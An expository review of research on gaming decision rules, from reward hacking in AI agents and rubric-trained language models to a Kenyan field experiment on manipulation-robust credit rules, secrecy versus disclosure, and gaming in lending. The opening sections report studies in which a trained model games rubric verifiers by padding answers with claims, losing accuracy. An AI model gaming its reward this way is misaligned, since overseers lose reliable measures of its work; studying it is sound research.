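Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as inevitable whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality of the work, but their proof also assumes that omitted qualities earn no reward at all. A single overall score can depend on every quality. They reply that one score gives the agent only one direction in which to improve, but that is enough if the direction is right. For example, an agent that maximised a score combining accuracy and clarity in the correct proportions would split its effort evenly between them. In practice, developers don't know how to compute such a score.

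The proof also assumes that effort on one quality doesn't improve any other. Wang and Huang accept that such spillovers would reduce the distortion, but say that some distortion would remain unless the omitted qualities were perfectly correlated with covered ones. The classroom example contradicts this. The teacher can't measure learning, and neither score tracks it perfectly, because cheating raises one and copying raises the other. Yet with suitable weights on the two scores, the student spends all their effort on studying.

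A fixed budget is another strong assumption. Suppose instead that the agent can use as much computation as it likes, with a constant penalty per unit, set so that the ideal plan again spends 50 units on each quality. The agent will then spend 12.5 units on accuracy, however large the reward for clarity is. That is still too little, because in this example the agent gives accuracy only half its true value, but a larger reward for clarity no longer draws effort away from accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a subject who faces a penalty for each unit of effort behaves like one with some fixed budget, but that budget can change when the rule does.

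A second theorem concerns agents that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a quality to check and that a fixed share of pairs of tools adds another. If every pair counts, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 40 tools create 820. An evaluation budget that grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools will therefore cover a shrinking share of the qualities. The assumptions don't imply Wang and Huang's further conclusion that reward hacking must get worse without limit.

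In the accuracy and clarity example, the agent loses about 5 per cent of the best possible value. If there are 100 equally important qualities and the evaluation covers one of them, with the same reward of 1, the loss is only 0.5 per cent, because the agent shifts only a little effort away from each of the other 99. If the developer puts the reward for all 100 on that one quality, the loss is 80 per cent. The loss therefore depends on the strength of the reward as well as on how much the evaluation covers, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis would suggest.

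### Evidence from models trained on rubrics

Wang and Huang report no experiments. They suggest giving the same model more tools and checking whether the qualities nobody evaluates get worse. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, includes a version of the distortion index that scores how well a set of tests covers each quality. That makes the index easier to use but doesn't show that it predicts what agents do.

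*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test, although they didn't design it as one. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A second model, the verifier, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

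Some of the reward hacking came from mistakes by the verifier. With a weak verifier, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the newly credited criteria early in the medical training and 65 per cent by the end. With a strong verifier, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. But the strong verifier didn't solve the whole problem. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the model trained with it, while judges who assessed the answers without rubrics preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

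*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) reports a similar split within the rubrics. The overall reward kept rising during training while the score for communication style stagnated and the score for conciseness steadily fell. The rubrics included conciseness, so omission can't explain its decline. In Wang and Huang's model, a covered quality can also lose effort if its reward is low relative to those for other qualities.

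These results are in the predicted direction, but they don't show that a limited budget of effort is the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics whose criteria could only add credit, and many of the criteria rewarded an answer for mentioning something. A model can meet more of these criteria by making more claims, which makes its answers less concise and gives them more chances to be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found correlations that support this explanation. If it is correct, the rewarded behaviour damages the other qualities directly, and giving the model more computation wouldn't repair them.

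## Fitting a rule that expects to be gamed, and the test in Kenya

The designers in the examples so far knew how hard it was for people to change their behavior in response to a rule. A real lender doesn't know this, and most experiments in the field avoid the problem by simulating the responses. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured the difficulty by paying smartphone owners in Nairobi to change particular habits. They used the results to fit decision rules that account for gaming, then tested the rules on people who could earn money by gaming them. They know of no earlier test of such rules against real gaming.

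### Building the response into the fit

Suppose a person's feature would have the value x if nothing depended on it. The designer gives each person a score of α + βx′, where x′ is the value the person presents, β is the weight on the feature and α is the intercept. Raising the feature by d adds βd to the score and, we assume, costs the person cd²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. The person stops when another step would cost as much as it gains, which happens at d = β/c.

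With several features, β is a list of weights and C is a matrix of costs. The best response is then

x′ = x + C⁻¹β.

The diagonal of C contains the cost of changing each feature by itself. The other entries show whether changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change. Each person can have a different C.

Ordinary regression chooses α and β to minimise the average squared error on the features people had before the rule existed. The *strategy-robust estimator* minimises the error on the features they will have afterwards:

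E[ (y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))² ],

where y is the target. This is the rule's performative risk, so if the costs are right, the result is the performatively optimal linear rule, whereas retraining can at best find a stable one. The method assumes that y stays the same when people respond, so it treats every response as gaming.

### Why differences between people matter

If c is the same for everyone, everyone raises the feature by β/c, which adds β²/c to every score. The designer can subtract that amount from α so that each person gets the score they would have had without gaming. The school in the earlier example did this when it subtracted 5 points to allow for the 50 books that every family had bought. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate a population in which everyone is equally able to game the rule. Making gaming easier didn't reduce the rule's accuracy,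 although people wasted more effort on gaming.

The lasting damage to accuracy comes from differences in people's ability to game. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give the example of a search engine that ranks websites by their text and metadata. A site may look relevant because it is relevant or because its owner is good at search engine optimisation. The search engine can't correct for this by subtracting the same amount from every site's score, because some owners do far more optimisation than others.

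A measure can lose information even when everyone is equally able to game it. If all students find practising for a test equally easy, and many reach the maximum mark by practising, a college can't tell those students apart.

### A worked example

Suppose the feature's natural value equals the target, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Half of the population can't game the feature, and the other half raise it by 2β when its weight is β. Ease of gaming, g, is therefore 0 or 2 with equal probability. Suppose also that g is independent of the target. With a weight of 1, a person with a target value of 2 who can't game the feature looks the same as a person with a target value of 0 who can.

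Each person's score is α + β(x + βg), and the target is x. The error is therefore

α + β²g − (1 − β)x.

Since g averages 1, the best intercept is −β², which removes the average effect of gaming. The remaining loss is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences between people. The second is the loss from differences in how easily they can game the rule.

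| How the designer chooses the weight | Weight β | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feature | 0 | 1 |
| Fits the rule to data from before people respond | 1 | 1 |
| Retrains until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Anticipates the response | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Before anyone responds to the rule, the feature equals the target, so a naive designer gives it a weight of 1. Once people respond, the loss is no lower than if the designer had ignored the feature, even with a corrected intercept. If the designer leaves the intercept at zero, the loss is 2.

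Retraining produces weights of 1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and settles at the stable weight of 0.68. The designer can do better by lowering the weight a little. A small cut from the best-fitting weight hardly worsens the fit, but it immediately reduces gaming, which makes the feature more informative. Frankel and Kartik prove that the optimal weight is below every positive weight at which retraining could settle, and describe the optimal rule as underutilising the data. A designer who chose 0.59 and then ran a regression on the new data would get a weight of 0.74, and would have to keep 0.59 even though 0.74 fits the new data better.

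Retraining gets most of the available improvement in this example, but it can do much worse in others. Frankel and Kartik show that when the people who game most easily are almost exactly those with the lowest true values, the stable rule can be hardly better than ignoring the feature, while the optimal rule is nearly perfect.

Whether to lower the weight also depends on what the designer wants to predict. A college may care about a student's skill at preparing for tests because the same skill will help in later courses, in which case gaming reveals something useful. In the worked example, the college should use a weight above the stable one if ease of gaming makes up more than about 38 per cent of what it wants to predict.

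### Scores that a lender can't undo

A designer can use a weight of 0.59 only if it can commit to that weight. A lender with many competitors may not be able to, because a rival that uses the data more fully will make better decisions about the same applicants. Frankel and Kartik expect competing colleges to have the same problem. Each college gives test results as much weight as the current data justify, which gives students more reason to study to the test and makes the results less informative for every college.

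*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) examines whether a scoring company could help. The company sees all of an applicant's features but gives the lender only a score. FICO, whose credit scores are the most widely used in the United States, is roughly in this position. Because the lender doesn't see the features, it can't restore the weight the company took away from one of them. It can still adjust the score as a whole, so the company has to choose weights that leave the lender no reason to adjust it.

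For example, suppose the target is the sum of two unrelated features, each with a variance of 1. People can game one of them exactly as in the worked example, but not the other, which might be the length of an applicant's credit history.

| Who controls what | Weight on the gameable feature | Weight on the secure feature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender sees both features and refits its rule | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
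| A company sets the score and the lender interprets it | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| The designer commits to the final decision | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

If the company used weights of 0.59 and 1, the score would understate the differences between applicants. A lender that noticed this would stretch every score by about 8 per cent, which would increase the reward for gaming. The company avoids this by overweighting the secure feature. Ball proves a general version of this result for linear scores. Under certain assumptions about how the features are related, the best score underweights some features and overweights others. The reduction is larger when people differ more in their ability to distort a feature, and when the feature is more informative about the target.

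### Why an ordinary penalty doesn't do the same job

Statisticians already have methods that reduce the weights in a regression. One of the most common is LASSO, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. As λ rises, the weights shrink and some fall to zero, which helps stop the model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample.

LASSO doesn't account for how easily people can change each feature. Björkegren and colleagues simulated two features. One was 1.4 times as strongly related to the target as the other, but eight times as easy to change. As they increased the penalty, LASSO dropped the feature that was hard to change, because it was the weaker predictor in the original data. The strategy-robust estimator instead moved weight towards the hard-to-change feature.

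In another simulation, with three features, half of the people found gaming ten times as easy as the rest. Ordinary regression had a mean squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded to the rule. Retraining on each round's data alternated between very bad rules without ever settling on one. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 6.9.

That comparison makes the new method look better than it was. The researchers chose the numbers to show that gaming can do great damage, and a rule that ignored all three features would have had an error of only about 10. Retraining also worked much better with a simple change, which was to refit the rule to all the data collected so far instead of only the latest round. The error then fell to 8.6 by the third refit and eventually to 7.2.

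### Measuring what gaming costs

The field experiment imitated digital credit, in which a phone app collects data on how people use their phones and a model turns it into a credit score. In 2018, about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. Lenders had already encountered gaming. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out how a lender approved loans, then taken $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

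Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to install their own app on the phones of 1,557 people. The app recorded more than 1,000 facts about how each person used the phone, such as the number of calls and texts, and offered a new "challenge" each week. In some weeks participants received a fixed payment whatever they did. In others they earned a randomly chosen amount for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Because the researchers assigned the offers at random, they could work out how much each payment changed behaviour, and from that the cost c.

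| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Extra actions per week for a payment of one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The last column is 1/c, the response the model predicts for a typical person. The pattern makes sense, because texts are cheap and making a call is easier than getting someone else to make one. The individual figures are less certain. A direct estimate for sent texts was 24.5 extra texts for each cent, with a standard error of 16.1.

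People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. People who rated their technical skills as advanced found it only about 9 per cent easier than others did, so a designer couldn't have used these ratings to predict most of the variation. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as the assumed cost formula implies, although people responded less to deductions than to rewards.

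Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. Participants who earned money for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to ring. Most of these side effects were too uncertain to use, so the researchers set them to zero in the final model.

### Standard and robust rules, hidden and disclosed

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so in the last stage of the experiment they paid people according to what a rule predicted about them. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that the participant was a high earner. Other challenges concerned characteristics such as marital status or score on a reasoning test.

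The researchers randomly varied the characteristic, the rule and how much participants knew about it. The standard rule came from LASSO and the robust rule from the new estimator. Some participants knew only which characteristic the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula in plain language and had a calculator that showed what they would earn. These were the two rules for income, in cents:

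| Behaviour | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.12 |

The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, which are harder to change, and greatly reduced the weight on sent texts.

The researchers judged each rule by comparing what it paid a person with what it would have paid based on the person's true characteristic. The next table gives the typical difference between the two (the root mean squared error), averaged over all the characteristics.

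| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23 per cent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). For the robust rule, Björkegren and colleagues report an increase of 9.3 per cent (standard error 4.2 points), but they measure it against the hidden standard rule, so it combines the effects of disclosing the rule and switching methods. Compared with the hidden robust rule, the increase is about 11 per cent.

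When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was $0.51 (11 per cent) lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was $0.19 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

When participants saw the formula, about 75 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5 per cent when the formula was hidden. Many of the individual changes were too small or variable to be statistically significant.

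The cost model was better at choosing a rule than at forecasting errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64, and $4.02 for the disclosed robust rule, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by avoiding weights that encourage gaming, which may not require precise cost estimates.

### Limits of the experiment

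The researchers chose the characteristics partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed. They acknowledge that this favours cases where gaming matters, so the average benefit may be smaller for an ordinary prediction task.

Some participants had also earned money for the same behaviours earlier in the study. When the researchers excluded them, the disclosed robust rule still did better than the disclosed standard rule, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68. However, the standard rule's error was higher when it was hidden, at $5.12, than when it was disclosed. That estimate is imprecise, but it makes the evidence for the 23 per cent loss in performance from disclosure weaker than the evidence for the robust rule's advantage under disclosure.

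The researchers also had to discard one week of data after a server failure, and a coding error meant that most of the robust rules were based on a slightly wrong distribution of gaming ability. By the final model's estimate, the median robust rule still achieved 90 per cent of the possible improvement.

The payments averaged less than $4 a week, similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time. But borrowers have to repay a loan, and someone who wants a mortgage has much more reason to game. The rules used at most three features so that participants could read them on small screens, whereas a commercial credit model may use hundreds. The recorded behaviour also explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income and reasoning scores. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reduce the damage from gaming, but not that it produces a good credit score.

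### Cheaper substitutes for measured costs

Running months of randomised payments is expensive, so a designer might prefer to drop the features that look easiest to game. Björkegren and colleagues used their cost model to predict how well this would have worked. For income, a standard rule limited to the half of behaviours hardest to change had a predicted error of $3.60 under disclosure, almost the same as the robust rule's $3.59 and well below the unrestricted rule's $3.88. For the reasoning test, dropping features made the standard rule very slightly worse. The researchers used the measured costs to decide which features to drop, and a designer without those measurements might choose badly.

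As another way to estimate costs, the researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviours. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Their answers implied that adding a call was about 1.4 times as costly as adding a text, while the measured ratio was about 14. For income, a rule based on the survey had a predicted error of $3.64, achieving most of the improvement that measured costs would have brought. For the reasoning test, the survey-based rule did no better than the standard rule.

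## Whether hiding the rule helps

In the Kenyan experiment, both kinds of rule were more accurate when participants couldn't see them. Many designers keep their rules secret without running an experiment, arguing that people can't game a rule they can't see. Suppose the lender with the 600-point standard could hide its cut-off completely, and applicants therefore did nothing to raise their scores. It could set the cut-off at 600 and approve exactly the qualified applicants. Applicants would also be better off than with a published cut-off of 610, because nobody would waste money on extra points.

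Hardt and colleagues note that fear of gaming is a common reason for secrecy in credit scoring, but they don't consider secrecy a robust solution. Rules leak, and outsiders can often infer them from decisions, as the Kenyan fraudster did with 30 SIM cards. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project asked the public for data to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. Hardt and colleagues still accept that some designers may need secrecy to get good results.

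### The price of opacity

A rule that people half know can work worse than one they know fully. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, consider a designer who prepares a rule for gaming, as if it were public, and then hides it. Subjects form an estimate f̂ of the real rule f from decisions about other people, and respond to the estimate. The *price of opacity* is

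err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

the share of wrong decisions when subjects respond to their estimate, minus the share when they respond to the real rule. If it is positive, the designer would do better to publish.

Suppose the lender hides its cut-off of 610, and applicants in the first group can still afford up to ten points.

| Cut-off that applicants expect | Who buys points | Qualified applicants whom the lender refuses |
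|---|---|---|
| 610, which is correct | Those between 600 and 610 | None |
| 609 | Those between 599 and 609, who all stop at 609 | Everyone between 600 and 610 |
| 612 | Those between 602 and 612 | Those between 600 and 602 |
| 620 | Those between 610 and 620, who didn't need to | Everyone between 600 and 610 |

Guessing the cut-off one point too low does as much damage as guessing it ten points too high, because everyone who acts on the low guess falls short. Guessing it two points too high excludes only the few who think they can't reach it.

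The lender could correct for these errors if it knew about them. If applicants always guessed one point too low, a cut-off of 600 would be perfect, because anyone gaming it would stop at 599. If they always guessed two points too high, the right cut-off would be 608, because they would aim for 610. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a designer who knows how people's estimates depend on the rule can learn a good rule from data in much the usual way. But a designer who hides the rule usually doesn't know what people believe about it.

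In their model, hiding a rule can only turn acceptances into refusals. Let E be the share of people whom the rule would accept if it were public but refuses when it is hidden. Each of these refusals either creates a mistake or corrects one, and it can't correct more mistakes than the public rule made. The price of opacity is therefore at least

E − 2 err(f, f).

Hiding a rule can't reduce mistakes much if the rule makes few when it is public. Hiding it can reduce mistakes when the public rule lets in many unqualified people, and Ghalme and colleagues give a simulated example.

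They also tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, with simulated applicants who learned from samples of other people's results. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and by about 4 points even when each applicant saw 4,096 examples. Applicants with few examples fared worst. Prosper's records also showed who knew whom. The rule would have accepted one borrower without any changes, but nearly all of that borrower's contacts had been refused loans. In the simulation, the contacts' results misled the borrower into making changes that led to a refusal.

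The experiment used Prosper's own risk grades rather than repayment to decide who was qualified, and a computer calculated the responses. The Kenyan results came from real people and suggest the opposite. But those participants had only a week for each challenge, whereas borrowers may have years to learn how a lender decides.

### Rules that change over time

Applicants may know last year's rule but not this year's. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models a designer who sees people one at a time and can change the rule after each. If the designer withholds the current rule, people respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, so when γ is close to 1, much older rules still affect how people respond.

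The comparison is between worst-case numbers of mistakes, assuming that some available rule would make none if people knew it. Let d measure how hard the rules are to learn without gaming. Let k_out be the largest number of feature sets one person can reach, and k_in the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same feature set.

| The current rule is | Worst-case mistakes, apart from constant and logarithmic factors |
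|---|---|
| Public | k_out · d |
| Withheld | At most k_in · k_out · d/(1 − γ), or the number of available rules if that is smaller |

Shao and colleagues construct cases in which the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable, and others in which k_in is.

For example, an employer who has long accepted certificate A may discover that only certificate B should count. If the employer announces the change, the next qualified applicant gets B. If not, qualified applicants keep arriving with A until the new rule outweighs the old one in their average. That takes seven refusals if the memory parameter γ is 0.9 and 69 if it is 0.99.

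The factor k_in reflects lost information. People who know they can't pass have no reason to change anything, so the designer sees their real features and can learn from a mistaken refusal. People who have to guess the rule may change their features and still fail. The designer then can't tell what their original features were, just as the lender can't separate the applicants who all stopped at 609.

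None of these results favours hiding the rule, although hiding it does less harm when memories are short or the designer has few rules to choose from. But the analysis covers only designers who don't randomise. It also assumes that a perfect public rule exists, whereas secrecy can help most when no public rule works well.

### Telling people part of the rule

Designers can also publish something true but incomplete, such as a list of the features the rule uses. In Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues' *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the designer announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one. Subjects start with shared beliefs about how likely each rule is, discard the rules outside the set and maximise their expected gain.

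In one of their examples, restated for the lender, scores are spread evenly between 600 and a maximum of 620, and only applicants at 619 or above are qualified. The best public cut-off is 620, but everyone above 610 finds it worthwhile to reach it, so the lender gets 45 per cent of decisions wrong. Now suppose the lender confirms only that the cut-off is either 618 or 620, and applicants think there is a 90 per cent chance that it is 618. The lender uses 620. An applicant at 615 raises their score to 618 and stops, because the last two points would cost a fifth of what approval is worth and raise the chance of approval by only a tenth. Only applicants above 619 find it worthwhile to go to 620, so the lender makes no mistakes.

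This works because applicants are nearly certain of something false, and many unqualified people pay for points that gain them nothing. The lender must also know what applicants believe, and would lose its advantage once they learned from one another's refusals.

If there is a single score and the cut-off is no lower than the true standard, full disclosure minimises the share of qualified people whom the designer refuses, whatever people believe. Under the same conditions, saying nothing never lets in more unqualified people than full disclosure does. The choice can therefore depend on which mistake the designer considers worse.

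*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes more cautious subjects, who make a change only if it would satisfy every rule in the announced set. In its example, a firm's coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not both. Candidates who want to be sure of passing must prepare for both, which may be too much work for someone who is weak in one. In a simulation designed to show the benefit, accuracy was 88.4 per cent with a public rule, 94.5 per cent with two possible rules and 99.2 per cent with three.

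Hiding only the cut-off helps much less, because cautious applicants treat the highest possible cut-off as the real one. If the lender said the cut-off was either 618 or 620, everyone above 610 would raise their scores to 620, and the lender's error rate would return to 45 per cent. So the same announcement can work perfectly or not at all, depending on how people deal with uncertainty. Both papers rely on theory and simulation, so neither shows which assumption fits real applicants better.

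### Copying people who were accepted

People who don't know a rule can imitate someone who has satisfied it. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a commitment to treat similar people alike encourages this, because people who make themselves similar to an accepted applicant can expect to be accepted too. In the paper's model, people can see the features of some accepted applicants and change their own to within a set distance of one of them. Their responses therefore depend on who else has applied, as well as on the rule.

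If the hidden cut-off is 610, an applicant with a score of 603 who knows a successful borrower with 612 will spend 0.9 to match it and get the loan. If the only successful borrower they know has 615, matching that score would cost 1.2, so they give up. Exact copying never falls short of a fixed cut-off, but it makes people spend more than they need to and favours those with successful friends. Approximate copying is riskier, because a sharp cut-off can give different results to people with nearly the same score. Someone who stops at 609 because a friend got a loan with 610 will be refused.

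### Rules that involve chance

A designer can discourage gaming without hiding the rule by making the decision partly random. Suppose the lender announces that the chance of approval is zero at a score of 595 and rises by 10 percentage points with each extra point, reaching 100 per cent at 605. Each extra point costs an applicant 0.1 and is worth at most 0.1, so nobody gains by buying one.

The lender now approves some applicants just below 600 and refuses some just above it. If there is one applicant at every tenth of a point, it makes about 25 mistakes. The public cut-off of 610 makes none, but the 100 qualified applicants between 600 and 610 spend about 50 in total on gaming. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, define a rule's *efficiency* as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming. The random rule is more efficient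 here. They prove that when a rule uses a single feature, under mild conditions on costs, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change that feature.

Randomness can also improve accuracy when the designer cannot raise the cut-off. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified and have the highest possible score, and the rest can copy them, but the effort cancels half the benefit of being accepted. Any fixed rule is right only half the time. If the designer instead accepts everyone with the top score and a random half of those without it, nobody copies and accuracy is 75 per cent.

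The lender may be tempted to break its promise to use a random rule. Once applicants have left their scores alone, it can do better by approving everyone at 600 or above and refusing the rest. Braverman and Garg prove that a random rule that is more accurate than every fixed rule always creates this temptation. The law may also require the same decision for applicants with identical features. Competition is another problem, because an applicant with a 50 per cent chance at each of three lenders has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting at least one loan. Braverman and Garg suggest that limiting designers to noisier information may be easier to enforce, and show that it can sometimes improve both accuracy and fairness.

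### Legal duties to explain

The law sometimes limits how much designers can hide. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. In 2025, it ruled that people must receive an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing only a complex formula isn't enough, but the court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. For an applicant who scored 603, that could come close to revealing the cut-off of 610. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests.

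These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package intended to cut businesses' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Member states agreed their position in October 2026, and three-way negotiations between the EU institutions come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A European Trade Union Institute study expects the amendments to weaken employees' data protection rights, according to Turki (2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*), who reported on it in mid-November, when they were still only planned. Uber drivers have used the existing right of access to defend their rights at work.

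In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people the right to a statement of specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must give the main reasons and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. It doesn't have to disclose the formula or how many points the applicant lost on each factor. The American and European duties therefore require disclosing only part of the rule, but anyone who collects enough explanations can estimate the rest.

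### When disclosure leads to improvement

People can also learn from explanations what to improve. But as the school example showed, disclosing the rule leads people to improve only if the rule makes improving a better use of effort than gaming.

Some rules fail this test so badly that letting people guess is better than publishing the rule. For example, publishing the lending rule that Xie and colleagues used would have encouraged people to take out more real-estate loans. The chatbots that had to guess the rule gave more sensible advice.

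People also have to understand what they learn and be able to act on it. A borrower who learns that they were refused a loan because of missed payments can start paying on time, but this helps only if they can apply again and the lender checks the new record.

A school could try to get the benefits of both disclosure and secrecy by announcing that study counts but not that books do. Families would study more, and the number of books would still reflect each pupil's home advantage, so the original score would remain perfectly accurate. This would last only until families found out about the books, and a legal duty to explain could force the school to tell them.

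## Gaming in lending and in eligibility scores

Most lenders and public agencies keep their formulas secret, but their records still show signs of gaming. Often an intermediary is responsible, rather than the person being scored. A loan officer types in an applicant's figures, a mortgage lender sells its loans to investors who know less about the borrowers, and a local official processes a family's questionnaire. Each intermediary may have their own reason to want a particular result.

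### Borrowers who rent a credit history

In the United States, a credit-card holder can add an *authorised user*, who may use the card but doesn't owe the debt. The account's full history then appears in the new user's credit record, including the years before they joined. Parents often add their children to help them build a record. Around 2007, companies began selling this benefit to strangers, a practice usually called *piggybacking*. A customer paid a fee, part of which went to a card holder with a good record, and became an authorised user without receiving the card or its number.

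Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, trace piggybacking to a rule intended to help married women. Some women couldn't get credit because lenders had reported couples' joint accounts only under the husband's name. Since 1975, Regulation B has required lenders to report accounts on which a spouse is an authorised user, and to consider those accounts when the spouse applies for credit. But lenders generally report all authorised users without indicating which are spouses, so a scoring firm can't count spouses without also counting strangers who have been added to an account.

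The three Federal Reserve economists simulated piggybacking by adding an account to each of 232,467 credit records from 2003. The account dated from 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and a perfect payment history. They scored the records with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to resemble commercial scoring models, and expressed the results as percentiles from 0 to 100.

Scores rose by 6.9 points on average. The gain was 19.4 points for people with no more than two accounts of their own and 3.5 points for people with more than ten. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, whose scores mark them as high risks, moved up to the next category, but only 7.9 per cent of those with two or more recent delinquencies did. These figures are close to an upper limit, because the added account was unusually good. Avery and colleagues couldn't tell how many people actually pay for piggybacking,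 since a stranger's account looks the same in the data as a parent's.

VantageScore, a rival to the FICO score, excludes authorised-user accounts, and FICO's owner decided to give them less weight. This decision also affects authorised users who never paid a stranger to add them to an account. The University of Illinois' *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap for Authorized User Accounts* (2007) cites a study in which 61 per cent of self-identified authorised users were women.

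Avery and colleagues refitted their model without these accounts to see how much accuracy it would lose. A standard measure of how well the scores separate good borrowers from bad ones fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was generally larger for people with few accounts or short histories. Piggybacking helps these people most, but genuine family accounts are also most informative about them, because lenders have little other information. Giving the accounts less weight, much like the underweighting that Frankel and Kartik recommend, would be a compromise between limiting piggybacking and keeping that information, but Avery and colleagues didn't test it.

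### Borrowers who overstate their assets

Applicants can also lie about what they own. Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that significantly more mortgage borrowers reported assets just above a round number than just below it. Honest reports should fall about equally on either side of a number like $50,000, so a surplus just above it suggests that some people exaggerated.

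Borrowers just above these thresholds were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, a large difference given the average rate of 20 per cent. For applicants with unverified assets, the difference was more than 40 points. A few hundred dollars of extra wealth can't explain such a gap, especially as it should make repayment easier. Many borrowers above the thresholds were presumably honest, in which case those who exaggerated were even worse risks than the group average. Misreporting was most common in areas with low financial literacy or little social capital.

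### Loan officers who try again

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's system rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically refused any rated worse than a cut-off. Loan officers couldn't overrule a refusal, but they could change the figures and ask for a new rating. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt. Most officers didn't know that a separate risk-management system kept them all.

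Officers earned a fee for each loan they made and lost nothing if the borrower defaulted. The average fee was about 20 times the extra payment for a rating one step better, so their main incentive was to get applications past the cut-off.

In one case from May 2009, when the cut-off was 11, an officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, so the system refused the application. The officer changed the income to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, which improved the rating to 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the system refused the application again. The officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

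Officers made more attempts when the first one failed, particularly if it narrowly missed the cut-off. In January 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The jump in repeated attempts moved to the new cut-off, which is strong evidence that officers were responding to the rule.

Some repeated entries must have been honest corrections, but the default rates suggest that others were not. Among otherwise similar loans, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a default rate 10 to 15 per cent higher, and there would be no obvious reason for this if every change were an honest correction. Defaults were also more common when officers made their changes quickly, and when the changes reduced a customer's recorded debts or expenses, which are easier to manipulate than income and assets. The bank required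 officers to keep documents such as salary certificates on file, and it checked a random sample of them, but only after making the loans.

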